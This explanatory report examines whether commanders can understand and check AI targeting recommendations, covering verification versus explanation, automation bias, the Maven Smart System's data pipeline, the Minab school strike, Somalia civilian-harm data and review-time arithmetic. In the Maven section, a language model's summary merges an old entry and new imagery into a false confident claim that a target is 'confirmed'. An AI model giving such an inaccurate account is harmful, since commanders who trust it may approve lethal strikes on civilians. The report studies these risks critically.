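# Can leaders understand and check AI recommendations in a crisis?

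## What it means to understand and to check a recommendation

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and presents warnings, rankings or proposed actions to a person who formally decides. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, for instance to detect aircraft in air defence. The older ones follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which developers fit the system to large collections of examples. Users often cannot tell how these systems reached an output, which is called opacity. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews reported uses by the United States and in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. It sorts the software by whether it describes past data, makes predictions or prescribes a course of action. Many products do more than one of these. A recommendation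 is any output that proposes a judgement or an action.

In an invented case, an officer at a brigade headquarters is watching drone video. The software draws a box around a vehicle on a country road and labels it "missile launcher", with a score of 91 per cent. In about two minutes the vehicle will reach a town, where a strike would endanger residents. If the officer accepts the label, the vehicle goes onto the artillery's target list. If she rejects it, the vehicle drives on, and if it is a launcher it may fire on her own side that night. The two minutes are her review time, which is the time between a recommendation's arrival and the deadline for acting on it.

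### Three things "understanding" can mean

The officer may know how the system works in general, for example that its developers trained it on summer photographs and that in tests it misclassified one truck in twenty as a launcher. She may know which features of this image raised the score and so led to this output. Or she may know whether this output is right, which depends on what is on the road rather than on how the software works.

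She can have any one of these without the others. In her position, the engineer who built the software would know a great deal about it in general. He would know from the error rate how often to expect a mistake, but not whether the software has mislabeled this vehicle. With a large learned model, he may also have no idea what in the image produced the label.

Suppose instead that the screen shades the part of the image that most influenced the label, and the shading falls on a long cylinder on the vehicle's back. If the shading is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually produced the output, an officer with no training on the software now knows why she got this label. The label could still be wrong, because a water tanker also has a long cylinder on its back. If a patrol close to the road then radios that it is looking at a water tanker, she knows the label is wrong, even if she has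 never heard of machine learning.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction between the true mapping from inputs to answers, *f*, and the model's mapping, *g*. The model errs on an input X when *f*(X) ≠ *g*(X). General knowledge of the software and the reason for one output both concern *g*. Whether the output is right concerns *f* or, equivalently when there are only two possible answers, the model's error. For example, an officer who knows that the label "launcher" is wrong also knows that the vehicle is not a launcher.

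Their main theoretical result is that explanations derived from *g* can improve a person's understanding of *g*, but can improve her understanding of *f* or of the error only if she already knows something about the task. The shaded cylinder, for example, is useful to an officer who knows what else on that road might carry a cylinder.

### Approving and checking

A check is a step that could reveal that a recommendation is wrong before anyone acts on it. Approval authorizes the action. The officer can approve by pressing a key whether or not she has checked the recommendation, and the log will show the same keystroke. One way to tell whether she checked is to ask if she would still have pressed the key had the vehicle been a tanker. If so, she approved the label without checking it.

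Much activity that looks conscientious fails this test. Rereading the score is not a check, and neither is confirming that the shading falls on the cylinder, because both would probably look much the same if the software had mistaken a tanker for a launcher. Watching the video again is a check only if she can tell the two vehicles apart at that resolution. The patrol's report is a better check, because a man with binoculars does not share the drone camera's errors.

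Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, base their account of when explanations help on this difference. They define verification as determining whether an answer is correct, and their example is a maze. The software's answer is that there is a way through, and it highlights a path. A person can follow the path in a few seconds to see whether it reaches the exit, whatever method the software used to find it. Without the path, she must solve the maze herself or trust the answer. The path can confirm the answer but not refute it, because a path that runs into a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Fok and Weld argue that most explanations in published experiments instead list the features that influenced the output, which describes the software's process but gives the person nothing to check the answer with. The shaded cylinder is an explanation of this kind.

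Reviewers also cannot tell from a record of agreement whether anyone checked the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first judgement already matches the advice, her final decision does not show whether she relied on it. If the software is reasonably accurate and the officer is competent, most cases will be like this. Officers who accept 98 per cent of recommendations may therefore be checking them carefully, or they may have become "rubber stamps", a worry that Nadibaidze and colleagues describe.

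### Where the person sits

With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. In the looser variant, a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can interrupt. If the officer does nothing, perhaps because of a radio call, the vehicle drives on under the first arrangement, but the artillery fires under the second.

Both terms describe a person's position in a procedure, not the quality of their judgement. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security and that more human control is sometimes worse. During an F/A-18's catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, for example, the flight manual tells the pilot to stay out of the loop and monitor closely, because a hand on the stick makes a crash more likely. US policy accordingly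 asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to control every step.

The example is good, but it does not apply easily to what the officer sees on screen. A catapult launch follows known physics and happens repeatedly, whereas an enemy disguising a tanker as a launcher involves human behaviour. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Kahn works, warns in its guidance to commanders that predictions about people, unlike predictions from physical laws, lack accurate models and direct observations.

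A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon in what happens after the output. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, provisionally characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a system may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, whereas the pilot of a remotely operated drone can decide all of that. The officer's software only displays a label on a screen. But the same classifier could be used in either kind of system, and the arrangement in which a strike goes ahead if she says nothing is close to being an autonomous weapon and arguably is one.

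Diplomacy has mostly concerned autonomous weapons themselves. The expert group's final report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which argues for a binding treaty, the final version omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A UN transcript records Turkey's statement that the wording does not require constant direct human control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one. Software that leaves every strike to a person's approval falls outside the group's characterisation of these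 weapons.

### Operator, commander, head of government

The officer is an operator. She sees the image, the box and the score, and she has seconds or minutes for each.

Her commander sees a map, perhaps on a product like the US military's Maven Smart System. The vehicle is one of forty symbols on it, beside some ranked plans for attacking them. He may have an hour. He wants to know which targets to hit first and what the enemy will do next, and CSET lists the second as a question whose uncertainty nobody can fully remove. His screen shows the word "confirmed" next to the vehicle's symbol, but it doesn't show the cylinder. Unless he asks, he will probably treat the officer's approval as a check.

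A head of government is even further from the video. An adviser may tell her in one sentence that the enemy has moved launchers toward the border, then give her two or three options. She usually has hours or days to question this advice, but in a nuclear alert she may have minutes, so higher rank does not always bring more time for review. Less is publicly known about software at this level. As of September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues found that most reported uses were at lower levels, in finding and ranking targets and supporting decisions during battle.

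### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission if she trusts software that has labeled a tanker as a launcher, and the artillery hits the tanker. She makes an error of omission if the software fails to mark a launcher and she doesn't act because nothing alerted her. Requiring her approval does not prevent errors of omission, because she has nothing to approve.

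Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the advice deserves trust. An officer may be showing algorithm aversion if they saw the software mistake a bus for a launcher last week and have overridden it ever since.

Calibrated reliance, called "appropriate reliance" in much of the literature, means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that reliance is what people do, whereas trust is an attitude. They also argue that a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system is not relying on it appropriately, even if her results are good, because she is not telling good advice from bad.

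### The question in testable form

Whether the officer's involvement improves accuracy depends on whether the final decision is compared with the software's label alone or with her own unaided judgement. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a combination that is more accurate than the person alone, and "synergy" for one that is more accurate than both the person and the machine. It illustrates the difference with two tasks from a single experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent, so the AI helped people but was more accurate without them. In classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

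Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the question into algebra. Let X be the truth, H the person's unaided judgement, A the machine's output and F the final decision, each with two possible values. Synergy requires both

Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X).

Assume that whenever the person and the machine agree, the final decision follows them. Then F can differ from A only where the person overrides the machine, and

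Pr(F = X) − Pr(A = X) = Pr(override corrects an error) − Pr(override discards a right answer).

So the officer improves on the software's accuracy exactly when her overrides correct more errors than they introduce. Likewise, the software improves on her unaided judgement exactly when it is right more often than she was in the cases where she gives way to it.

Suppose the software labels 90 vehicles in 100 correctly and the officer overrides it ten times. If six overrides correct an error and four discard a correct label, the number of correct labels rises to 92. If she picks the ten at random, she will on average correct one label and spoil nine, and the number falls to 82. The more accurate the software is, the better she has to be at telling its errors from its correct labels. Campagner and colleagues studied radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI and found that rejecting its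 advice lost more correct answers than it gained. The radiologists kept a correct judgement against wrong advice 202 times and a wrong judgement against correct advice 238 times. Their accuracy with the AI's advice was 77 per cent, compared with 76 per cent unaided and 80 per cent for the AI alone.

Across 106 experiments analysed in 2024, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two performed best alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the same pattern for generative AI across 420 papers, although only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes allowed a comparison with the AI alone. Results varied widely around both averages. The participants in the earlier set included doctors, students and paid online workers, so the averages are a weak guide to how an officer with two minutes to decide would perform.

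Accuracy is also a narrow measure. A missed launcher and a water tanker struck by mistake each count as one error, though the consequences differ. A strike on a correctly labeled target can still be unlawful, because the law of war also requires the attacker to take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct answer. The vehicle on the road has a correct label, but if the officer rejects the AI's label and the vehicle disappears into the town, she may never learn what it was.

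That lack of feedback may itself limit how well people work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 average, found tentative evidence of higher synergy when experimenters told participants how their decisions had turned out. Most of the studies had overlooked such design features, so the average may be poor partly because participants had no chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

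## How raw data becomes a recommendation on a commander's screen

The officer with the drone video judged one label on one vehicle, but the recommendation her commander sees has been through more steps. Software gathers data from many sources, picks out objects, merges reports that seem to concern the same object, proposes some objects as targets, matches them with weapons and summarises the result. Each step makes the material easier to use but can leave out something the commander would need to check the recommendation.

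The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The software company Palantir became the main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, including NATO allies. Public accounts describe its functions but not how much of each item's history it keeps, so Maven may avoid some of the losses common in this kind of processing.

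An invented case illustrates those losses. In 2016 an analyst lists a building on the edge of a port town as an ammunition store, based on a report from a single informant. In 2019 the army moves out and a furniture maker moves in, but the entry is still uncorrected when a war begins in 2026.

### From many feeds to one map

In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. That number comes from *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Data about a target can include drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents. Many of the formats are incompatible. Analysts used to consult the data on separate machines, sometimes from printouts, but Maven puts it on one map.

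To do this, software has to translate each source into common fields such as position, type and time, and it can lose remarks that fit no field. Time is especially easy to get wrong, because one record can have different dates for when somebody saw the building, when an analyst made the entry and when the platform last copied it. In the invented case, the platform copies the target database every night and displays only the date of the copy. The entry from 2016 therefore arrives with a position, the category "ammunition store" and yesterday's date, but no mention of the informant.

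Computer-vision models meanwhile search the images and draw labelled boxes like the one on the officer's screen, usually with a score. Maven shows these boxes in yellow. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a similar process for satellite images, in which an algorithm processes the image after the satellite passes over and the whole staff sees the detections in real time.

The label can hide how close the decision was. If a model gives an object 55 per cent for "truck" and 40 per cent for "bus", the box may read only "truck". Objects that score below the display threshold get no box.

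A box also does not show the conditions in which the model drew it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. Someone who sees only the resulting symbol on a map would find such a change hard to notice. Maven's first models could also be very inaccurate. Manson puts their detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept. Those figures do not show how accurate current models are.

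A correct detection can still mislead, because detecting a vehicle does not show who is in it. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, recounts that 300 metres away Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A survivor, who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his friends were driving home after work. Shabibi writes that they were labourers at an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged what it was.

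In the fusion step, software works out which reports concern the same thing, often because they are close together in space and time. It then combines these detections and records into one object with one symbol. This keeps a commander from counting the same truck four times, but it can also hide how many separate sources contributed to the symbol and whether they disagreed.

In the invented case, a drone films two trucks at the building's loading bay, and the vision model gives "truck" a score of 88 per cent. The software attaches this sighting to the old entry. How likely is it now that the building holds ammunition? Suppose the analyst was 90 per cent sure in 2016, that one in ten such sites passes into civilian hands each year, and that none returns. Ten years later the probability is

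0.90 × 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.31.

If furniture makers have trucks at their loading bays as often as armies do, the sighting should leave this at 31 per cent. But the software may ignore the age of the entry and count the trucks as a second, independent sign of ammunition. It could then combine the two scores as

1 − (1 − 0.90)(1 − 0.88) ≈ 0.99.

The symbol now shows 99 per cent, although the evidence supports 31 per cent. The formula belongs to the invented case and does not describe Maven. It contains two errors that any fusion software has to avoid: it treats a ten-year-old judgement as fresh, and it uses the probability that the vehicles are trucks as the probability that the building is an ammunition store.

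Independent confirmation is evidence from a second source that does not share the first source's likely errors. The trucks would provide it only if they were more common at ammunition stores than at furniture workshops. Someone who had recently been inside the building could provide it.

### From the map to a proposed strike

A target nomination is a proposal to attack a particular object. The nomination process narrows a large number of objects to a shorter list, and people do much of this work. In the 18th Airborne Corps, staff check detections against a high-payoff target list, which sets out the kinds of target whose loss would most help the commander's plan. Probasco describes soldiers narrowing the candidates to lawful targets before setting priorities.

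At this point a degree of uncertainty usually becomes a yes or a no. In the invented case, everything above 80 per cent goes forward, and later steps treat 81 per cent the same as 99. The building passes because ammunition stores are on the list, but this check only tests whether an ammunition store is worth attacking, not whether the building is one. An officer who opened the original entry would find the year and the lone informant, but the symbol shows neither.

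Next the platform pairs targets with weapons. According to CSIS, a user can select a detected target and compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank the candidates. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same interface.

The ranked list leaves out the options below the cutoff, and often the reasons for the order. It also leaves out any remaining doubt about the target, because every option assumes that the target is correct. For the furniture workshop, the commander might see an aircraft 12 minutes away, a missile battery and an armed drone, but not the option of sending the drone to take a closer look. A commentary in War on the Rocks uses the phrase "triage trap" for this effect, in which an automated workflow determines which options a commander sees.

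A language model may then turn a mass of detections and documents into a paragraph of text. Maven's language tools have run on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. He also said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

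A paragraph has little room for the origin and date of every item. A language model also sometimes produces statements that none of its inputs support. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that the US military knows about this problem and does not yet have a sufficient fix. But a model can mislead without making this error, as it does in the invented case when it writes, "Active ammunition store, confirmed by recent imagery of vehicles loading." There was an entry for an ammunition store, and recent imagery did show vehicles loading, but the sentence combining them is false.

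Experience with one model may not carry over to the next. During a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which requires the Pentagon's suppliers to remove Claude from products used in Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. Operators who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong may have to start again with a different model.

Finally, the proposal goes up the chain of command for approval. Maven adjusts the display to the user's role and security clearance, so allies can work on the same platform without seeing everything. This can also hide a report's source from the person who has to approve the strike. If the informant's report is more highly classified than the map, the commander sees only a symbol, a score of 99 per cent, a one-sentence summary and three ranked options.

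Some of the information missing from the screen may still be in the system. CSIS describes users moving easily between sensors and reviewing the software's labels, so the commander's staff could probably open the drone video. They would see trucks at a loading bay, which fits both an ammunition store and a furniture workshop. The date and the informant would help them far more, if the platform kept that information, someone has the clearance to open it and someone thinks to look. Manson describes an artillery targeter who found himself repeatedly clicking "accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

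Being able to trace a nomination back to its data also matters after a mistake. The War on the Rocks commentary cites the American review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators cannot do this if nobody can trace the nomination, so the same error can happen again.

### Twenty people, 1,000 decisions, 5,000 targets

Accounts of Maven often repeat three figures about its scale. They differ in how much anyone has actually demonstrated.

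Probasco wrote in an August 2024 study that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had shown it could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise in June 2023.

This result was demonstrated in exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, with no enemy hiding among civilians. The comparison includes no definition of "performance" and no error rate, and Probasco says that details of the system would not be appropriate to publish. Later accounts make stronger claims. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000, and they date this to 2022. CSIS dates the same result to exercises in 2023 and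 2024.

Probasco reports that army leaders wanted firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* described this as the "ultimate goal". C4ISRNET reported an official's claim that processing a target now takes less than a minute. At exactly a minute each, a team handling one target at a time would get through 60 in an hour. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

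GZERO Media cites Manson for the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. The claim probably comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who says in Manson's book that language models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The agency has produced vision models for Maven, so the official was not a neutral source. The figure also describes how many targets the system could process, not how many anyone checked, approved or struck.

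### The case for speed and accuracy

The military argues for using AI because it collects more data than people can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. If software flags the few images that matter, people can at least look at those, which should reduce errors of omission.

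Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, speaking for the US side in the war with Iran, wrote that AI tools can cut processes from hours or even days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, the US Army's V Corps reports a "radical compression" of its decision cycle.

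One argument that Maven improves accuracy is that it reduces manual copying. Before Maven, people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Each transfer was a chance to mistype a coordinate or leave out a warning, and using one platform removes many of those transfers. Software also does not get tired. The older process led to terrible mistakes too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an American aircraft's strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

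These are good reasons to expect fewer errors of some kinds, but they are not measurements. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates. Much depends on how a staff uses the time it saves. More targets can get a proper check if the 18 minutes of analysis become several hours, but if commanders use the time to process ten times as many targets, each may get no more attention than before. The military mostly measures success by speed and staff numbers, which look equally good in both cases.

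A single platform can also spread a mistake. When analysts kept separate records, one of them might have had a newer photograph of the furniture workshop and objected. When they all work from the same map, they see the same entry, so their agreement no longer shows that they have separate evidence.

### The war with Iran and the school in Minab

According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Press reports describe the use of Claude through Maven during the war.

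The 1,000 strikes on the first day took place in a real war, so they are better evidence of scale than an exercise. It is still hard to say how much of that output was due to the software. The number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. Planners can prepare fixed targets such as bases long before a war, so Maven may not have found 1,000 targets that day. The total does not show how many of the targets were what the planners believed them to be.

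One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that a Tomahawk cruise missile killed at least 168 people there. More than 100 of them were under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval installation. Amnesty International, which calls the attack an unlawful US strike, examined satellite images and found that the school building had once been inside the military compound. A wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016.

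This history suggests that a target record still treated the building as part of the base. If so, the Minab strike resembles the invented case, and a recent image or a date on the record might have exposed the error. But the wall and the missile do not prove this. Planners may have known about the school and entered the wrong coordinates for a neighbouring building, or the missile may have missed its aim point, which a newer image of the school would not have prevented.

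The same evidence does not show what role, if any, AI played. American forces used Maven in the campaign, so the platform may have displayed the building, ranked it or paired it with a weapon. But an outdated record can also lead to a strike without any AI, if a planner copies it into a target folder by hand. If Maven did display an old record that people had written and never corrected, calling the cause simply an AI error or a human error would be misleading.

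To settle the matter, investigators would need the intended aim point to see whether the missile hit where planners had aimed it. They would also need the target record, with the date of its last review, to see whether planners thought the building was military. To see whether Maven had any part in that belief, they would need the log of what the software displayed and who approved it.

### Early use in Somalia

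A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate in general. Shabibi's November 2026 analysis, which Airwars and The Intercept published together, uses records from Airwars, a British organisation that tracks reports of civilian harm from military strikes. According to Manson, Maven's AI reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compares the records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after it.

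Bot Mutiny reports that alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and that the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

About 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the rise in average deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.52. Had the average stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

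Maven's goals include finding more targets and speeding up the process of attacking them. If this leads to more strikes, total civilian deaths could rise even if each strike is slightly safer.

But the comparison cannot show that Maven caused either part of the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The analysis has no comparison group that might separate these effects from Maven's, such as a similar region with the new rules but without Maven.

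The records have limits too. Much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from a different organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (Airwars, *US Forces in Somalia*), so the data source changed partway through the second period. Official figures are of little help. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child it killed in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

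Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to claims that it did, but a modest improvement would not have shown up in these data. Researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven to estimate its effect, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

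## How much checking fits into the time available

The officer with the drone video had two minutes because the vehicle was about to reach a town. Workload can also limit the time for checking. When recommendations keep arriving faster than a team can examine them, either a backlog builds up or each one gets less attention.

Suppose N reviewers receive R recommendations an hour and share them evenly. Together they have 3,600·N seconds of working time in that hour, so the average review time is

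t = 3600·N / R seconds.

With 20 reviewers and 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation gets 72 seconds of one reviewer's time. If a proper check takes ten minutes, each reviewer can do six an hour and the team can do 120, which is 12 per cent of the total. Checking every recommendation would take 167 reviewers.

These inputs come from different settings, so the result is only illustrative. Twenty is roughly the size of the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell in exercises, 1,000 an hour was army leaders' goal for their firing units, and the ten minutes is an assumption. The formula also overstates how much the team can check, because it assumes that nobody takes a break and that work arrives at a steady rate. If half of the 1,000 recommendations arrive in the first ten minutes and need an answer at once, each gets 24 seconds. If two people have to examine every recommendation separately,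 the time for each examination falls from 72 seconds to 36.

### Choosing what to leave unchecked

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a ten-minute check always reveals an error. A team that can't check them all has to decide which kinds of errors it is more willing to miss.

The team could check 120 at random, which would catch about 12 of the 100 errors and miss 88. It could still use the sample to estimate how often the software errs. If 12 of the 120 turn out to be wrong, the rate for the whole hour is probably between 5 and 15 per cent, and a commander who had expected 1 per cent has a good reason to stop. But he would not know which of the other 880 recommendations are wrong.

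Checking the riskiest 120 should catch more errors, provided the team can identify them. If half of the errors are among those 120, the team catches 50. Ranking by the software's score is easy, but it misses errors that the software makes with high confidence, such as the furniture workshop that scored 99 per cent as an ammunition store. The team could instead rank by consequences and check every proposed strike near homes. It might then miss more errors in open country, where mistaken strikes would probably kill fewer civilians.

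It could also give all 1,000 recommendations 72 seconds each. That is enough time to notice coordinates in the sea or a bus labeled "tank", but rarely enough to call a patrol or find out how old a target entry is, so errors that look right on the screen can still get through. This option also produces the most reassuring log, because every item has a person's approval beside it.

Finally, the team could slow the flow to 120 recommendations an hour and check them all. No wrong recommendation would get through, but 880 would wait, and about 790 of those would be correct. If they concern launchers that are about to fire, people on the team's own side will die because of the delay. Raising the score an object needs to appear on the screen has a similar effect, except that nobody sees what is waiting. A commander who finds all these options unacceptable may prefer to let the machine act alone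 within fixed limits, with nobody reviewing individual cases.

### Advice under a running clock

In the calculation, a reviewer checks equally well until time runs out. Experiments suggest that time pressure also changes how people use advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens, using each alien's symptoms and treatment rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one that treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

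The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the acceptable one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so it would have scored 0.70 on its own. Some participants saw its recommendation and a short explanation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A smaller group got no advice, and another group got a random mixture of all three arrangements.

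In the main experiment, 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. One timer counted down the session, and the other showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which participants could exceed. The table gives the averages without timers and then with them. "Poor advice copied" is the share of cases in which a participant gave the AI's answer even though a better one existed.

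| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Without timers, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. With timers, those who saw the advice first were faster and copied more of the poor advice.

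Yet with timers, answering first did not measurably improve the average score (the two groups scored 0.74 and 0.76). It also took about a third longer, so a team that adopted it would get through about a quarter fewer cases in the same time. That could still be worthwhile in targeting, where striking a water tanker is far worse than losing half a point, but the experiment does not show that it would be.

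The scores are also the best argument for giving AI advice to people in a hurry. Timers lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.51 for people without advice, but by only about 0.03 for people with it. The advice therefore raised scores about twice as much under time pressure, even though people followed it less critically. People added little to the 0.70 that the AI scored alone.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 participants, gave weaker results. It switched the timers on and off in five-minute blocks, and people who saw the advice first did not copy significantly more of the poor advice when the timers were on. This is probably because participants who had worked with a timer kept the same pace after it was turned off. If headquarters staff do the same, an analyst who learned to approve targets in a minute during an offensive may still take only a minute when there is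 more time.

Time pressure can also make people rely less on AI. In a study by Cao and colleagues that Swaroop's team discusses, people formed their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and they usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. Both findings would make sense if people who run out of time keep the answer they already have. When the software's label is on the screen from the start, they would keep the software's answer.

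Requiring everyone to answer before seeing the advice may also waste time. Swaroop's team split participants in half by how much poor advice they copied. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the half that copied more scored about 55 per cent when they saw the advice at once and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way, but took longer when they had to answer first. People's tendency to copy stayed fairly stable through the session, so a headquarters might be able to identify the officers who need the extra step.

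Because the AI was a simulation with a fixed error rate, the age of the experiment matters less than it would in a test of real software. The puzzles are a bigger limitation. The participants were not experts, nobody would die from a mistake, and the screen showed everything needed to check the advice. An officer checking a ten-year-old target entry would not have the fact she needed, however much time she had.

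### Lavender, Gospel and the 20 seconds

The best-known dispute over review time in a real war concerns two Israeli systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects as possible targets, and Lavender deals with people. Former military chief Aviv Kochavi said Gospel produced 100 targets in one day during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, whereas the military had previously produced 50 a year. As *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out, these figures count targets produced, not strikes. According to official figures cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues, the military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day.

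In April 2024 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of the Israeli AI system Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes an officer who did dozens of these checks a day and felt that he or she added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The investigation does not name the officers, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

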